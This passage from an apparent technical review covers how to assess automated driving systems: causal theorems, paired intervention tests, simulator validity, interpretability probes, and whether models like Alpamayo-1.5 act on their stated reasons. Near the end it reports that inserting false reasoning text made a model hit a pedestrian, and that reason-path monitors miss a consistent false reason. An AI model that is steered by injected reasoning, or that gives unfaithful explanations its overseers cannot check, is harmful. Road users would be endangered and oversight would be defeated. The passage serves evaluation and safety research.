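The range of changes is a larger obstacle. The original theorem requires good performance after every local change to every relevant variable, including changes that never happen in nature, such as ice on a hot day. A fleet encounters only the situations that arise in the cities where it drives. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, but less.

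The theorem also measures regret against the best possible decisions, whereas crash statistics compare the agent with human drivers. A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers could therefore still have large regret.

The best decision must also depend on how likely different conditions are. Richens and Everitt exclude tasks where one policy is best in every environment, because an agent could follow it without any causal knowledge. For example, a car that could measure the grip on the bend exactly could choose the right speed without knowing what had made the road slippery. A shuttle that always moves at walking pace also needs little knowledge of ice, but it is slow.

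Sensors and low speeds can therefore reduce how much causal knowledge an ADS needs. The theorem is most relevant when the car has to act on indirect evidence, for example by slowing down before a bridge because the air is cold.

### Agents with long-range goals

The follow-up *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. It proves that if an agent can complete long sequences of sub-goals, its choices contain a model of what is likely to happen after each action, whatever the agent's design or training. This setting suits driving better because the agent's actions can affect its surroundings.

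The accuracy of the model depends on the number of sub-goals, n, and the failure rate, δ, measured against the best possible agent. For an event with probability P, the error is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With 101 sub-goals and a failure rate of 10%, the error for an event with P = 0.5 is at most 0.075. For an event with P = 0.001, the error is at most 0.0047, which is nearly five times the event's probability. An agent could therefore perform well without having learned much about rare events, which include many of the deadliest events in traffic.

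Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But they proved that agents whose goals involve only the immediate result of their next action don't need such a model.

The assumptions still do not fit driving well. The agent must see the complete state of its environment, the environment must follow fixed probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other. A car cannot see a child behind a van, and it cannot return to the state before a fatal crash. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) extends the result to agents with incomplete information, provided that someone can reset the situation and repeat it, which is possible in a simulator but not on a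 road.

A predictive model is also weaker than a causal one, because it can correctly predict that a cold road will soon be icy without showing whether the cold caused the ice. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. They add that their proof shows that an agent's choices contain a model but doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

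### What this means for learned systems

The theorems support Koopmann and colleagues in one respect. If the theorems' assumptions hold, a system that relies only on associations must go wrong under some changes, and good results on familiar roads do not show which ones.

But the theorems apply regardless of how a system was built, so a network that performs well under enough changes has acquired causal knowledge, even if nobody programmed it in. This undermines the idea that machine learning is inherently limited to learning associations. Robust behaviour is evidence of causal knowledge that an assessor can collect without examining the network's internals.

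Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data fit several models equally well. For example, recordings in which drivers always brake when a dashboard light is on do not show whether the light causes the braking. Data from varied or deliberately altered situations can distinguish between the possible explanations.

For an assessor, the variety of conditions therefore matters more than the number of miles. Ten million more miles on the same streets would make the estimated crash rate more precise, but they would reveal little about whether the system recognises a pedestrian by their body or their shadow. Engineers could learn much more about this from a few hundred tests in which they vary the two separately.

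### What two policy reports recommend

ITF recommends that authorities do more than compare overall risk. They should compare similar driving with similar driving, check whether risk has shifted from one group to another, and set a higher threshold while the human baseline remains uncertain. Developers should report incidents with the distances driven and the conditions. Authorities should also keep updating and randomising test scenarios so that manufacturers cannot design a system around a known set of tests.

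To keep known risks from returning, the report also recommends systems designed so that people can explain how particular inputs led to particular decisions. It calls on authorities to develop the expertise to enforce this, but predicts that doing so will be difficult because most people with the necessary skills work for private companies.

AITHENA, an EU-funded project on explainable AI, proposes indicators for measuring how explainable a system is. In *Lessons learned and policy recommendations*, Wijbenga, Linden and colleagues (2025) argue that type approval was made for static systems and is often inadequate for ones that change as they learn. They call for clear guidelines on explainability, privacy and ethical behaviour, and consider monitoring after sale essential.

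The explanations sought in these reports are causal claims about the driving system, for example that it braked because it detected a cyclist. Such claims would help an assessor predict when the system might fail. But a system could brake for a cyclist for the right reason and still have no model of what makes roads slippery.

### Whether safe driving requires causal understanding

Nobody has shown that an ADS needs a causal model of traffic to be safe. Waymo's record suggests that a system can be considerably safer than the average driver within a limited ODD. This does not refute the claim that causal knowledge is necessary, because we cannot tell from the record whether the system lacks such knowledge. The theorems do not prove the claim either, because driving only partly satisfies their assumptions and an ADS can avoid many changes by staying within a narrow ODD.

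The claim is much stronger if it concerns what an authority needs to justify an approval. A system might be safe without anyone understanding why, but nobody could establish this from its driving record before a large fleet exists. The manufacturer has to explain why evidence from earlier software, other cities or a simulator applies to the vehicle it wants to sell, and that explanation depends on causes. The network itself needs causal knowledge only where it must cope with changes that its sensors, speed limits and ODD do not handle.

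## Testing a driving system by changing one thing at a time

An assessor can learn much about what a driving system responds to without examining the inside of its network. The assessor shows the system two versions of a scene that differ in one feature and compares what the car does. This is an intervention, like placing an object in the car's path in the EU valet-parking tests. If nothing else changed and the difference in the car's behaviour is larger than the normal variation between runs, the test shows that the feature affects that behaviour.

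The test starts from a causal relation in the safety case, for example that a child near the kerb is a reason to slow down. The assessor builds pairs of scenes around that relation and writes down in advance whether the car's action should change within each pair. The assessor then runs the scenes and counts overreactions, where the car responds to something irrelevant, and missed reactions, where it ignores something that matters.

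A test that counts only one kind of error can easily mislead. For example, a car that never brakes would pass a test that counts only overreactions. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* reports that some ways of making a finished planner steadier worked only because they also hid road users that should have affected its path.

The assessor also has to run the same scene several times, because a simulator can produce different outcomes from the same test (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*). If the car's speed varies by up to 2 km/h when nothing has changed, a difference of 1 km/h between two versions is not evidence that the change had an effect.

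### A child behind a parked van

Suppose a car drives along a residential street towards a white van parked at the kerb. A child stands behind the van, hidden from the car's sensors. The road is dry, and nobody else is about. The car takes half a second to react and can then brake at 7 metres per second squared. If the child steps out when the car is 12 metres away, the car can stop in time from just under 36 km/h, so the assessor requires it to pass the van no faster than that. If wet leaves reduce the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the limit is just under 29 km/h.

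The assessor varies four factors in turn, returning to the base scene each time.

| Factor | Base scene | Changed scene | Prediction | Error if the car does otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van's colour | White | Red | Same speed, within 2 km/h | Overreaction |
| Distant cyclist | None | Rides away on a separate path, 80 metres ahead | Same speed, within 2 km/h | Overreaction |
| Child's visibility | Hidden | Head and shoulders in view | Slows to 20 km/h or less | Missed reaction |
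| Road friction | Dry asphalt | Wet leaves | Passes at 28 km/h or less | Missed reaction |

The leaves have to be visible. If the assessor lowered the friction value in a simulator but left the road looking dry, the car could not detect the lower friction before it braked, and the test would be unfair.

The predictions for the child and the leaves are speed limits because a slow car may not need to change its speed. A car that passes every parked van at 18 km/h meets both limits, even if it has detected neither the child nor the leaves. The assessor should therefore record whether the speed changed as well as whether it was low enough. To find out whether the slow car detects children, the assessor would need a harder scene, in which the child steps out.

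Another useful test is to remove the hidden child. The car should behave exactly as before. If it speeds up, the simulator is probably giving it information that no real sensor could supply.

Varying one factor at a time misses effects that appear only when factors are combined. A red van should make no difference while the child is hidden, but a child in a red coat may be hard to pick out in front of it. Testing every combination of the four factors takes 16 runs per street instead of five.

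### How many pairs to run

One street proves little, so the assessor draws streets, van positions and approach speeds at random from the ODD. The sample size follows from the same reasoning as Kalra and Paddock's count of miles without a death, with pairs in place of miles. For 95% confidence that the system errs in less than a proportion p of such pairs, the number of error-free pairs, n, must be at least:

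n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 299 pairs for an error rate below 1% and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. If one error occurs, the 1% limit requires 473 pairs instead of 299.

Each of the four comparisons needs 299 pairs of runs, but all four can use the same base-scene runs, so the plan takes 299 × 5 = 1,495 runs. The stricter limit takes 14,975 runs, which is a small job in a simulator but a very large one on a test track.

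A system with half the permitted error rate would usually fail this test, just as it would usually fail a test that required a set number of miles without a death. To pass reliably, a manufacturer needs an error rate well below the limit or an agreement to use a larger sample in which a few errors are acceptable.

The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose the assessor uses only 30 streets and runs ten variations on each. If the car's errors depend mainly on the street, there are effectively 30 independent trials, and an error-free result supports an error rate below 9.5%, not 1%.

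Even a perfect result applies only to the kind of scene the assessor sampled. It does not cover children behind hedges or vans on streets outside the operational design domain (ODD). A later software version would need a new test.

A car that passes all four comparisons responds to the visible child, but perhaps only because of her coat. The assessor can check this with another pair of scenes, in which a coat hangs on a fence, but there will always be some other feature that accompanied the child in every scene. The car may also have learned to drive slowly on brown roads without any representation of grip, and would then fail on black ice. Failures are easier to interpret than passes. If the car repeatedly slows down for red vans and not for white ones, its speed depends on something that should not affect it, however good its average results are.

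### Deleting road users from recordings

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun et al., 2022) applied this idea to traffic recorded by Waymo's cars. It tested models that predict the Waymo car's path from a map and the movements of surrounding road users. Five people watched each 20-second recording and marked every car, cyclist and pedestrian that influenced how the Waymo car drove. They were told to include doubtful cases, and a road user counted as relevant if even one of the five had marked it. On average, only 13% of road users were relevant.

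The researchers then deleted all the other road users and ran the models again. Each model proposes six paths, and its error is the average distance between the path the car took and the closest of the six. Deleting the irrelevant road users changed this error by an average of 25% to 38%, depending on the model.

Comparing average errors would have hidden most of this. For one model, MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because many predictions improved while others got worse. The error in each scene changed by an average of 0.141 metres, whether up or down, and by more than a metre in a small share of scenes.

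The models did give more weight to the road users that mattered. Across models, deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 metres on average, compared with 0.051 metres for an equal number of irrelevant ones. Deleting every irrelevant road user leaves an unusually empty street, and part of the 25% to 38% may be due to that. Roelofs and colleagues also found scenes in which the models seemed to use other vehicles to work out where the road went, although they had a map.

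These models only predicted a path, and a shift of 14 centimetres often makes no practical difference. To judge whether such errors are dangerous, researchers have to test systems that drive the car or at least plan its path.

### Later tests of driving systems

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) tested six published driving systems on edited versions of real camera images. The researchers either removed a pedestrian or darkened the scene to look like night, and measured how far the planned path moved. For all six systems, darkening the image moved the path further on average than removing the pedestrian.

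Yang and colleagues also looked at 787 cases in which the path planned without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of that person. Restoring the pedestrian led to a clearly safer path in only 15 of them, or 1.9%. Most of the recordings came from a stationary car, so they created many of these cases by setting the speed input to 4 or 8 metres per second. A false speed may distort the output of a planner that relies heavily on that input. But the result was much the same at the recorded speeds, with a clearly safer path in 1 of 53 cases.

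The systems never drove in this test, and each plan covered only two and a half seconds, so some systems might have braked later. Unlike a collision count, though, the study showed that one system, DiffusionDrive, made plans that rarely came near pedestrians because they went only half as far as the human driver did, much like the car that passes every van at 18 km/h.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests driving systems in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. It uses 100 pairs of routes with the same location and traffic, where one route in each pair contains something new. On average, seven learned systems completed 22.8% fewer of the changed routes than of the originals. A hand-written driver with full information about the scene completed 95% of the changed routes, so most of them were possible to complete.

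TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0 both seem to have learned to change lanes in response to a familiar piece of equipment, not because something blocked the road. TransFuser++ normally steered around some of the construction sites, but failed every time after the researchers removed the main warning sign. PlanT 2.0 failed when they removed the traffic cones and left the large sign, even though it receives the exact position of every object.

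Overreactions caused much less trouble in these tests. When the new object was irrelevant, such as a construction site in another lane, most systems did nearly as well as before, although two of them drove about 10% slower. Performance fell most in scenes that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting in front of a completely blocked road. These results seem to contradict those of Yang and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. Yang and colleagues recorded every movement of the planned path, whereas a car in these tests could slow down needlessly and still complete its route. An assessor needs both measures, since needless braking can cause a rear-end collision that would not show up on a route with little traffic.

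### Checking relations instead of right answers

Testers often don't know exactly what speed or steering angle is right for a scene, which software engineers call the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking a relation between two outputs, for example that the car drives the same way past a red van as past a white one. An early example is DeepRoad, which transformed the environment in driving scenes and looked for inconsistent behaviour (*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2026). Another tool, Decictor, makes small changes that don't alter the best path and searches for cases where the system departs from that path (*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, 2025).

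Writing these relations by hand is slow. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to extract them from local traffic rules and to generate the changed scenes. For example, a rule about giving way at crossings implies that a car should slow down when the tester adds a pedestrian who is about to cross. Traffic rules suit an approval procedure because they are public and binding. But they mostly describe what drivers must respond to, rather than what they should ignore, such as the colour of a van.

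Two outputs can satisfy a relation and both be wrong. For example, a car that passes both the white van and the red van at 60 km/h is consistent, but it is driving too fast each time. The plan for the parked van therefore combines relations with speed limits.

Generative models could produce changed scenes with little effort. *X-World* (2026) presents a model that generates video for all of a car's cameras and responds to the car's actions, and proposes it as a test bench for end-to-end systems. It is hard to get a model to change one thing and leave the rest alone. *TrafficImag* (2026) tests this with generated roadside video in which one road user behaves differently than in the recording. A video passes if the starting scene is correct, the chosen road user does what the tester asked, its interactions with others make sense, and unrelated traffic stays the same. The best generator met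 all four conditions in 55% of cases.

At that rate, an assessor would need to generate about 544 pairs to get 299 valid ones. Discarding the invalid pairs could also bias the sample, because generators probably fail more often in complicated scenes, where the driving system may also fail.

Zhang and colleagues measured a similar fault in video from a car's own camera. They replayed 186 short episodes in CARLA with the car moving differently to get the correct video for comparison. They scored two world models on a scale where 0 means an event in the recording, such as a car pulling out, had vanished, and 1 means the model reproduced it. The models scored 0.38 and 0.31, and copying evidence from the recording into the new view raised the scores to 0.70 and 0.67. A pair meant to differ only in the car's speed is useless if the other car also disappears. For now, an ordinary simulator gives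 cleaner pairs because the tester can change one value and leave the others fixed.

### What can spoil a comparison

People disagree about what is relevant to driving. Of the road users that Roelofs and colleagues treated as relevant, 24% were marked by only one of the five people. Yang and colleagues regard lighting as irrelevant, but a careful driver may well slow down at night, so a changed plan is not necessarily a mistake. The direction of the change is better evidence of a mistake. Three of the six systems planned to go faster in the darkened images, one of them by 37%, which cannot be justified as caution. An assessor should agree with the manufacturer on the expected direction before the test and report disputed factors separately.

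A tester who removes road users one at a time can miss some that are relevant. If two pedestrians block the road, the car should still stop when either one is removed, so neither seems relevant. Roelofs and colleagues give this case as a reason for relying on human judgement instead of single deletions. In a simulator, the tester can also remove both pedestrians together.

A driving system might react to any traces that editing leaves in an image. Yang and colleagues checked their images with a separate detector, which found the pedestrian in every original and still found something there in 8.5% of the images after removal. They also edited patches of empty road. These edits moved the planned path 5% to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did, so the traces explain only a small part of the effect. Any assessor who uses edited images should include such a control.

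In a closed-loop test, the two scenes start with only one difference between them. Once the car brakes for the child, the driver behind it may brake too, and later differences have several causes. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) deals with this by specifying what certain other road users do, such as having the vehicle ahead keep its current speed. This makes the comparison cleaner but removes reactions that would occur on the road. The assessor could use fixed behaviour to judge the car's first response, and reactive traffic to judge whether the situation ends safely.

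Publishing a test makes it easier to pass. *Fail2Drive* forbids training on its scenes, but a manufacturer seeking approval has a strong incentive to do so, and an outsider could hardly prove it. Training on varied scenes can bring real improvement. When Roelofs and colleagues randomly deleted stationary road users while training one model, its average change in the deletion test fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. But a manufacturer that repaints every van in its training data removes one shortcut and may leave others. An authority can publish the method but keep its choice of factors and scenes secret until the day of the test.

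### From the simulator to the road

The UN and EU rules require credible simulation, which for paired tests means the simulator must include the causes under study. Koopmann and colleagues suggest using the causal graph as a checklist. If the graph has an arrow from black ice to friction, the simulator must be able to represent black ice and account for it when calculating friction. This is a minimum requirement, since a simulator can include an effect but get its strength wrong. They add that there is no widely applicable measure of a simulator's validity with an agreed pass mark.

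A simulator can also contain patterns that don't exist on real roads. In CARLA's standard scenes, emergency vehicles take the right of way from other cars. When Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced the emergency vehicle with an ordinary car, two driving systems had more collisions. They had apparently learned that only emergency vehicles take the right of way, and a test in the standard scenes would have scored this error as good driving.

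In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) study the general problem of when researchers can apply an effect measured in one setting to another where they cannot experiment. They call this problem transportability. The analyst draws a causal graph and marks each variable that may behave differently in the two settings. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives a mathematical condition for deciding from this graph whether the effect can be applied in the second setting.

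In the simplest case, the settings differ only in how common some condition is. For example, if simulated scenes take place at dusk more often than real encounters do, the assessor can reweight the error rates, as in Burton's calculation for pedestrians in low sun. This is valid if the car behaves the same way in simulated dusk as in real dusk. Reweighting can't correct for a simulator that renders dusk badly, so in that case the assessor needs real images or a real car.

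Manufacturers usually have the most real data for ordinary conditions, such as dry roads. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026), a general paper on validating simulators, examines when a simulator's good results under one condition support trusting it under another. Such trust is reasonable if the simulator uses the same internal model for both conditions and there are at least some real data for each. It is doubtful if the change introduces a different mechanism. By this standard, a simulator validated on dry asphalt deserves some trust at a slightly higher speed, but not on wet leaves.

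Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, show how widely simulated and physical results can differ. They ran a small model car around obstacles on an indoor track and repeated the tests in simulation. They also combined the two methods in vehicle-in-the-loop tests, where the physical car moves but receives simulated sensor data, and in mixed-reality tests, where it receives real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table gives the number of failed runs.

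| System and course | Physical car | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

Simulation raised a false alarm on the difficult course with the end-to-end system and gave false confidence in the other two cases. To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The physical car then completed all eight runs, so the fault lay in perception. The tests were few and used a toy-sized car, but they suggest that unrealistic sensor data can matter more than unrealistic steering and braking. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator may be good enough for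 testing a planner but unsuitable for testing perception.

Matching results don't prove that a simulator is adequate either. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network that chooses the same steering angle in a real image and its synthetic copy, but relies on lane markings in one and on artefacts in the sky in the other. For each image, they searched for a small change that would alter the network's output, then compared where these changes fell in the real and synthetic versions. Across ten image generators and three perception networks, similar outputs were at best a weak sign that the network had used similar evidence. Comparing how the network responds to the same change in both images is therefore safer. If removing the lane markings alters the steering in the real image but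 not in the synthetic one, the simulator is unsuitable for that test.

On a test track, the sensors, tyres and light are real. A tester can cover the van with coloured sheets, move a dummy child on a rail and spread wet leaves. In their review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues call for matching simulated runs with physical ones and reporting every combination of pass and fail, because a failure that the simulator misses is more dangerous than a false alarm.

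If each track run takes 15 minutes, 59 pairs of runs for one factor take about 30 hours. If no errors occur, the assessor can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate on that track is below 5%. Adding 299 error-free simulated pairs does not automatically lower that figure to 1%, because the simulator may miss errors that would occur on the track. The assessor can either run 299 pairs on the track, at about 150 hours per factor, or accept an argument that the simulator reproduces everything in the scene that affects the car's response. The assessor faces the same question when applying track results to the street. Yang and colleagues compared results from Boston and Singapore and found that the systems ranked in largely the same order on two of their measures, though many of the exact values differed.

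## Examining a driving system's internal workings and stated reasons

Paired tests reveal only the effects of changes that an assessor thinks of trying. An assessor who can look inside the network might find an influence that nobody suspected, and then design test scenes to examine it. Some newer driving systems write out reasons for their actions, which would be very useful if the reasons were true.

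### Heat maps

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of a camera image by how much they seem to affect the network's output. If a car brakes and the map is brightest over a pedestrian, the car seems to have braked for the right reason. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which classifies such methods, distinguishes explanations that look right to a person (plausible) from those that match what the network does (faithful).

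An assessor can check a map by covering parts of the image. Suppose a car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the map attributes 4 of that to a pedestrian's body and 0.5 to the pedestrian's shadow. Covering the body reduces the braking by only 1, while covering the shadow instead reduces it by 4.5, so the map was wrong by 3 for the body and 4 for the shadow. The map's infidelity is the average of the squared errors, which is 12.5 here and would be 0 for a perfect map.

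A faithful heat map of this car's network would be brightest over the shadow, so a map can be faithful even when the network uses the wrong evidence. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) makes the same point after experiments with planted shortcuts. It also found that a map can be unfaithful even when it looks sensible or the network resists the shortcut. Heat maps are most useful for deciding what to cover or remove in the next test.

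### Probes

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that engineers train to read a quantity, such as the speed of the car ahead, from a network's internal activity. They record the activity in many scenes where they know the quantity, fit the probe to some of the scenes, and test it on the rest. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses probes to look for a network's plan for its own car and its predictions about surrounding vehicles.

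Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, probed three networks that forecast the movements of road users. The probes classified road users by type, speed, acceleration and direction with high accuracy. On one of the two datasets, accuracy for direction reached 80% early in training. But these networks receive past speeds and accelerations as inputs, so a probe would be expected to find them in the early layers.

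A successful probe shows that a network contains certain information, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. Suppose the planning part of a network receives two numbers, the distance to the car ahead in metres and that car's speed. The planning part has learned to brake at 8 − 0.2 × distance, in metres per second squared, and to ignore the speed. A probe can read the speed perfectly, but at a distance of 30 metres the automated car brakes at 2 metres per second squared whether the car ahead is pulling away or standing still.

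A failed probe is weak evidence too. The network may store the speed in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### Changing the internal activity

To find out whether the network uses the speed, an assessor can change the second number and see whether the braking changes. This is the same kind of intervention as in a paired test, but inside the network.

Real networks rarely represent a quantity in one place, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things (*Driving the Wrong Way*, 2026). Researchers therefore look for a direction, which is a pattern of change across many neurons. Taş and Wagner compared a network's activity for fast and slow road users and extracted the main difference. Adding a multiple of this pattern to the activity changed the network's forecasts, which remained physically feasible.

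They also used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that represent the activity as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing. With these features, the forecasts changed more evenly as the researchers strengthened the pattern.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a simple planner with one camera. Grouping the features they found recovered the intended route with 98.3% accuracy, although nobody had labelled the routes for this purpose. More importantly, strengthening single features steadily changed the path's curvature, its sideways position or the braking, which shows that these features influence the path.

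The same technique can turn a probe into a causal test. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) took the directions its probes had learned and added them to the activity of models that describe images. The descriptions could change as expected while remaining accurate about the rest of the scene. The models weren't driving, though, so the experiment doesn't show that a driving system would use the same information to brake.

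A feature that clearly makes the car brake could still represent either a person or a person's shadow. To tell which, the assessor has to show the network a shadow without a person and a person without a shadow, and record when the feature becomes active. Switching the feature off in scenes with a pedestrian then shows how much of the braking depends on it. Large changes to the feature can push the network into a state that never occurs on the road, so the assessor should keep them within the range seen in normal driving.

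### Alpamayo-R1 and its chain of causation

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and produces a driving path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, presents such a model, which writes a short reason before each path, for example that it is slowing down for a pedestrian at a crossing. NVIDIA trained the model on 700,000 video segments with explanations like this, each of which the company calls a "chain of causation".

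A typical label concerns a moment about half a second before the human driver did something new. Annotators first watched the two seconds before that moment and marked what might matter, such as a red light. They then watched the next six seconds, chose the driver's decision from a fixed list and explained it using only things they had already marked. This prevented them from attributing the decision to something that happened later. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote most of the labels by a similar procedure, and people wrote or checked roughly a tenth.

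GPT-5 also graded the labels, and its grades agreed with human graders' in 92% of cases. But neither the human graders nor GPT-5 could rerun the scene without the pedestrian to see whether the driver would still have braked. The labels are therefore informed guesses about causes, and a model trained on them learns to write what a sensible onlooker would say.

NVIDIA used a set of rules to measure whether the model's stated reasons matched its paths. Software converted each path into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compared them with the behaviour described in the text. Each pair scored 1 if both speed and steering matched, and 0 if either differed or the software couldn't interpret the text. The table shows results for a small version of the model after ordinary training and after reinforcement learning with different rewards.

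| Training | Quality of reasons (0 to 5) | Agreement with path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for good reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| The same rewards and one for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for the quality of its reasons, its explanations improved but matched its paths less often. Rewarding agreement between explanations and paths corrected this, but NVIDIA was then rewarding the model for the same thing it measured. About one in six pairs of explanations and paths still failed the check.

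Training with reasons also improved the driving. On difficult scenes, the best of six proposed paths had an error of 0.87 metres, compared with 0.99 metres for a version trained without reasons. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of cases instead of 17%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scenario. NVIDIA also had the model drive a test car on city streets without human intervention.

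*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from the ride-hailing company Uber, reports that the successor, Alpamayo-1.5, has a stronger language model, more training data and reinforcement learning aimed specifically at making its reasoning and actions agree.

### Why a correct reason may not explain the path

When a driving model writes that it is slowing down for a pedestrian, the sentence may have no effect on the car, even if there is a pedestrian and the car slows down. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that write reasons, points out that some models produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without the path depending on the text. The features are then a confounder that makes the text and path agree.

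Better driving also doesn't show that a model's stated reasons are the ones it acted on. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves a model's performance from reasoning that reflects how it chose its action. Learning to write reasons may help a network detect pedestrians sooner, even if it doesn't use those written reasons when it plans the path.

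In Alpamayo-R1, the part that produces the path receives the text together with the visual information and the car's recent motion. The text can influence the path, but the system can also produce a path without relying on the text. It would be difficult to make the system rely on the text alone, because a short sentence cannot carry all the geometry needed for steering.

An assessor can test a stated reason by changing either the text or the scene. For the pedestrian example, the test would include these changes:

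| Change | Expected result if the reason is faithful |
|---|---|
| Replace the reason with "the road is clear", and leave the images alone | The car brakes less |
| Reword the reason without changing its meaning | The path stays the same |
| Remove the pedestrian from the images, and let the model write a new reason | The text no longer mentions a pedestrian, and the car no longer brakes for one |
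| Remove a parked car that the reason doesn't mention | The path stays the same |

The rewording is a control for models that react to any unfamiliar wording. The parked car is a test for causes that the stated reason leaves out. The assessor should start by feeding the model's own text back in unchanged, to check that the replacement procedure itself has no effect. Nguyen and colleagues did this in 24 experiments, and the paths did not change at all.

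### What happened when researchers changed the reasons

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the stated reasons of four models and, for comparison, blanked each model's cameras. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's stated decision moved its path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a harmless rewording did. That is 19% of the 3.28 metres the path moved when they blanked the cameras. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more when the researchers deleted the text or replaced it with filler than when they changed its meaning.

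AutoVLA steered in the direction given in its text in 187 of 202 scenes, although the content of that text had little effect on its path. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. This measure may be too harsh on Alpamayo-1.5, because its reasons often describe a small move within the lane, and on a curved road the path can still end on the opposite side from the one stated.

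Nguyen and colleagues found a similar contrast in the CARLA simulator. ORION's text agreed with its driving more often than either Alpamayo model's did. But when the researchers inserted text that ORION had written while braking, the text's meaning did not influence the predicted path. The path became 0.44 metres shorter with the original text, 0.43 metres shorter with its words shuffled into nonsense, and 0.85 metres shorter with the word "depicts" repeated.

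The meaning of the inserted text affected Alpamayo-1.5's driving plans. On an empty road, a false report of a pedestrian or a stopped car made it plan to slow down, and an instruction to accelerate made it plan to go faster. When the researchers kept inserting the report of a stopped car, the vehicle travelled 20 metres less than normal in about six seconds. These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads, because NVIDIA trained the model on real images and it may have relied less on the unfamiliar simulated ones.

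In *CausalDriveBench*, by contrast, replacing Alpamayo-1.5's stated reasons did not change its path, but that test used a single scene. The results are compatible if the stated reasons affect the path mainly when the images are ambiguous. Manalu and colleagues' figure of 19% comes from real driving scenes, so it is probably the better guide to how much the reasons usually influence the path.

A faithful reason can also be dangerous, because a model that wrongly writes that the road is clear can act on that mistake and crash. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted the false statement that the road was clear. Alpamayo-1.5 hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped without the false statement. The same statement had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. An assessor who finds that a model's reasons are faithful therefore also has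 to check how often they are wrong.

Changing the scene tests both a driving model's stated reason and its planned path. When Manalu and colleagues erased the object a model had cited, its new explanation no longer mentioned the object, but its new path did not always match the explanation. Foutter and colleagues instead added hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 gave a suitable reason in 17% of cases and planned a suitable path in 15%, but did both, with the reason and path consistent, in only about 5%. A planner they had trained to keep its reasons consistent with the scene and its path reached 8%. The difference is about two scenes, and none of the models had been trained on artificial images.

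Some researchers want to use a driving system's stated reasons as a warning signal while the car is driving. *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed Alpamayo-R1's camera images and found that its path shifted by an average of 21.8 metres when the stated reason changed, compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. A severe disturbance could have changed both, so this doesn't show that the change in reason caused the shift, but a correlation is enough for an alarm. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies a monitor that checks whether the reason and the path agree. It could catch a car that announces a stop and keeps going, but not one that gives a false reason consistent with its path.

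### Modular and end-to-end designs

In a modular system, an assessor can delete the pedestrian from the list of detected objects and see whether the planner still brakes, or add a pedestrian that isn't there and see whether the planner brakes for it. Neither test requires a probe or a sparse autoencoder. If the planner receives only the list, the assessor also knows that the planner cannot be using the pedestrian's shadow or anything else in the image.

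This establishes what the planner uses, but the perception network that produces the list may still have recognised the pedestrian by the shadow. A list also discards information. Posture may show that a person is about to cross, and an end-to-end network can use this even if no engineer thought to list it.

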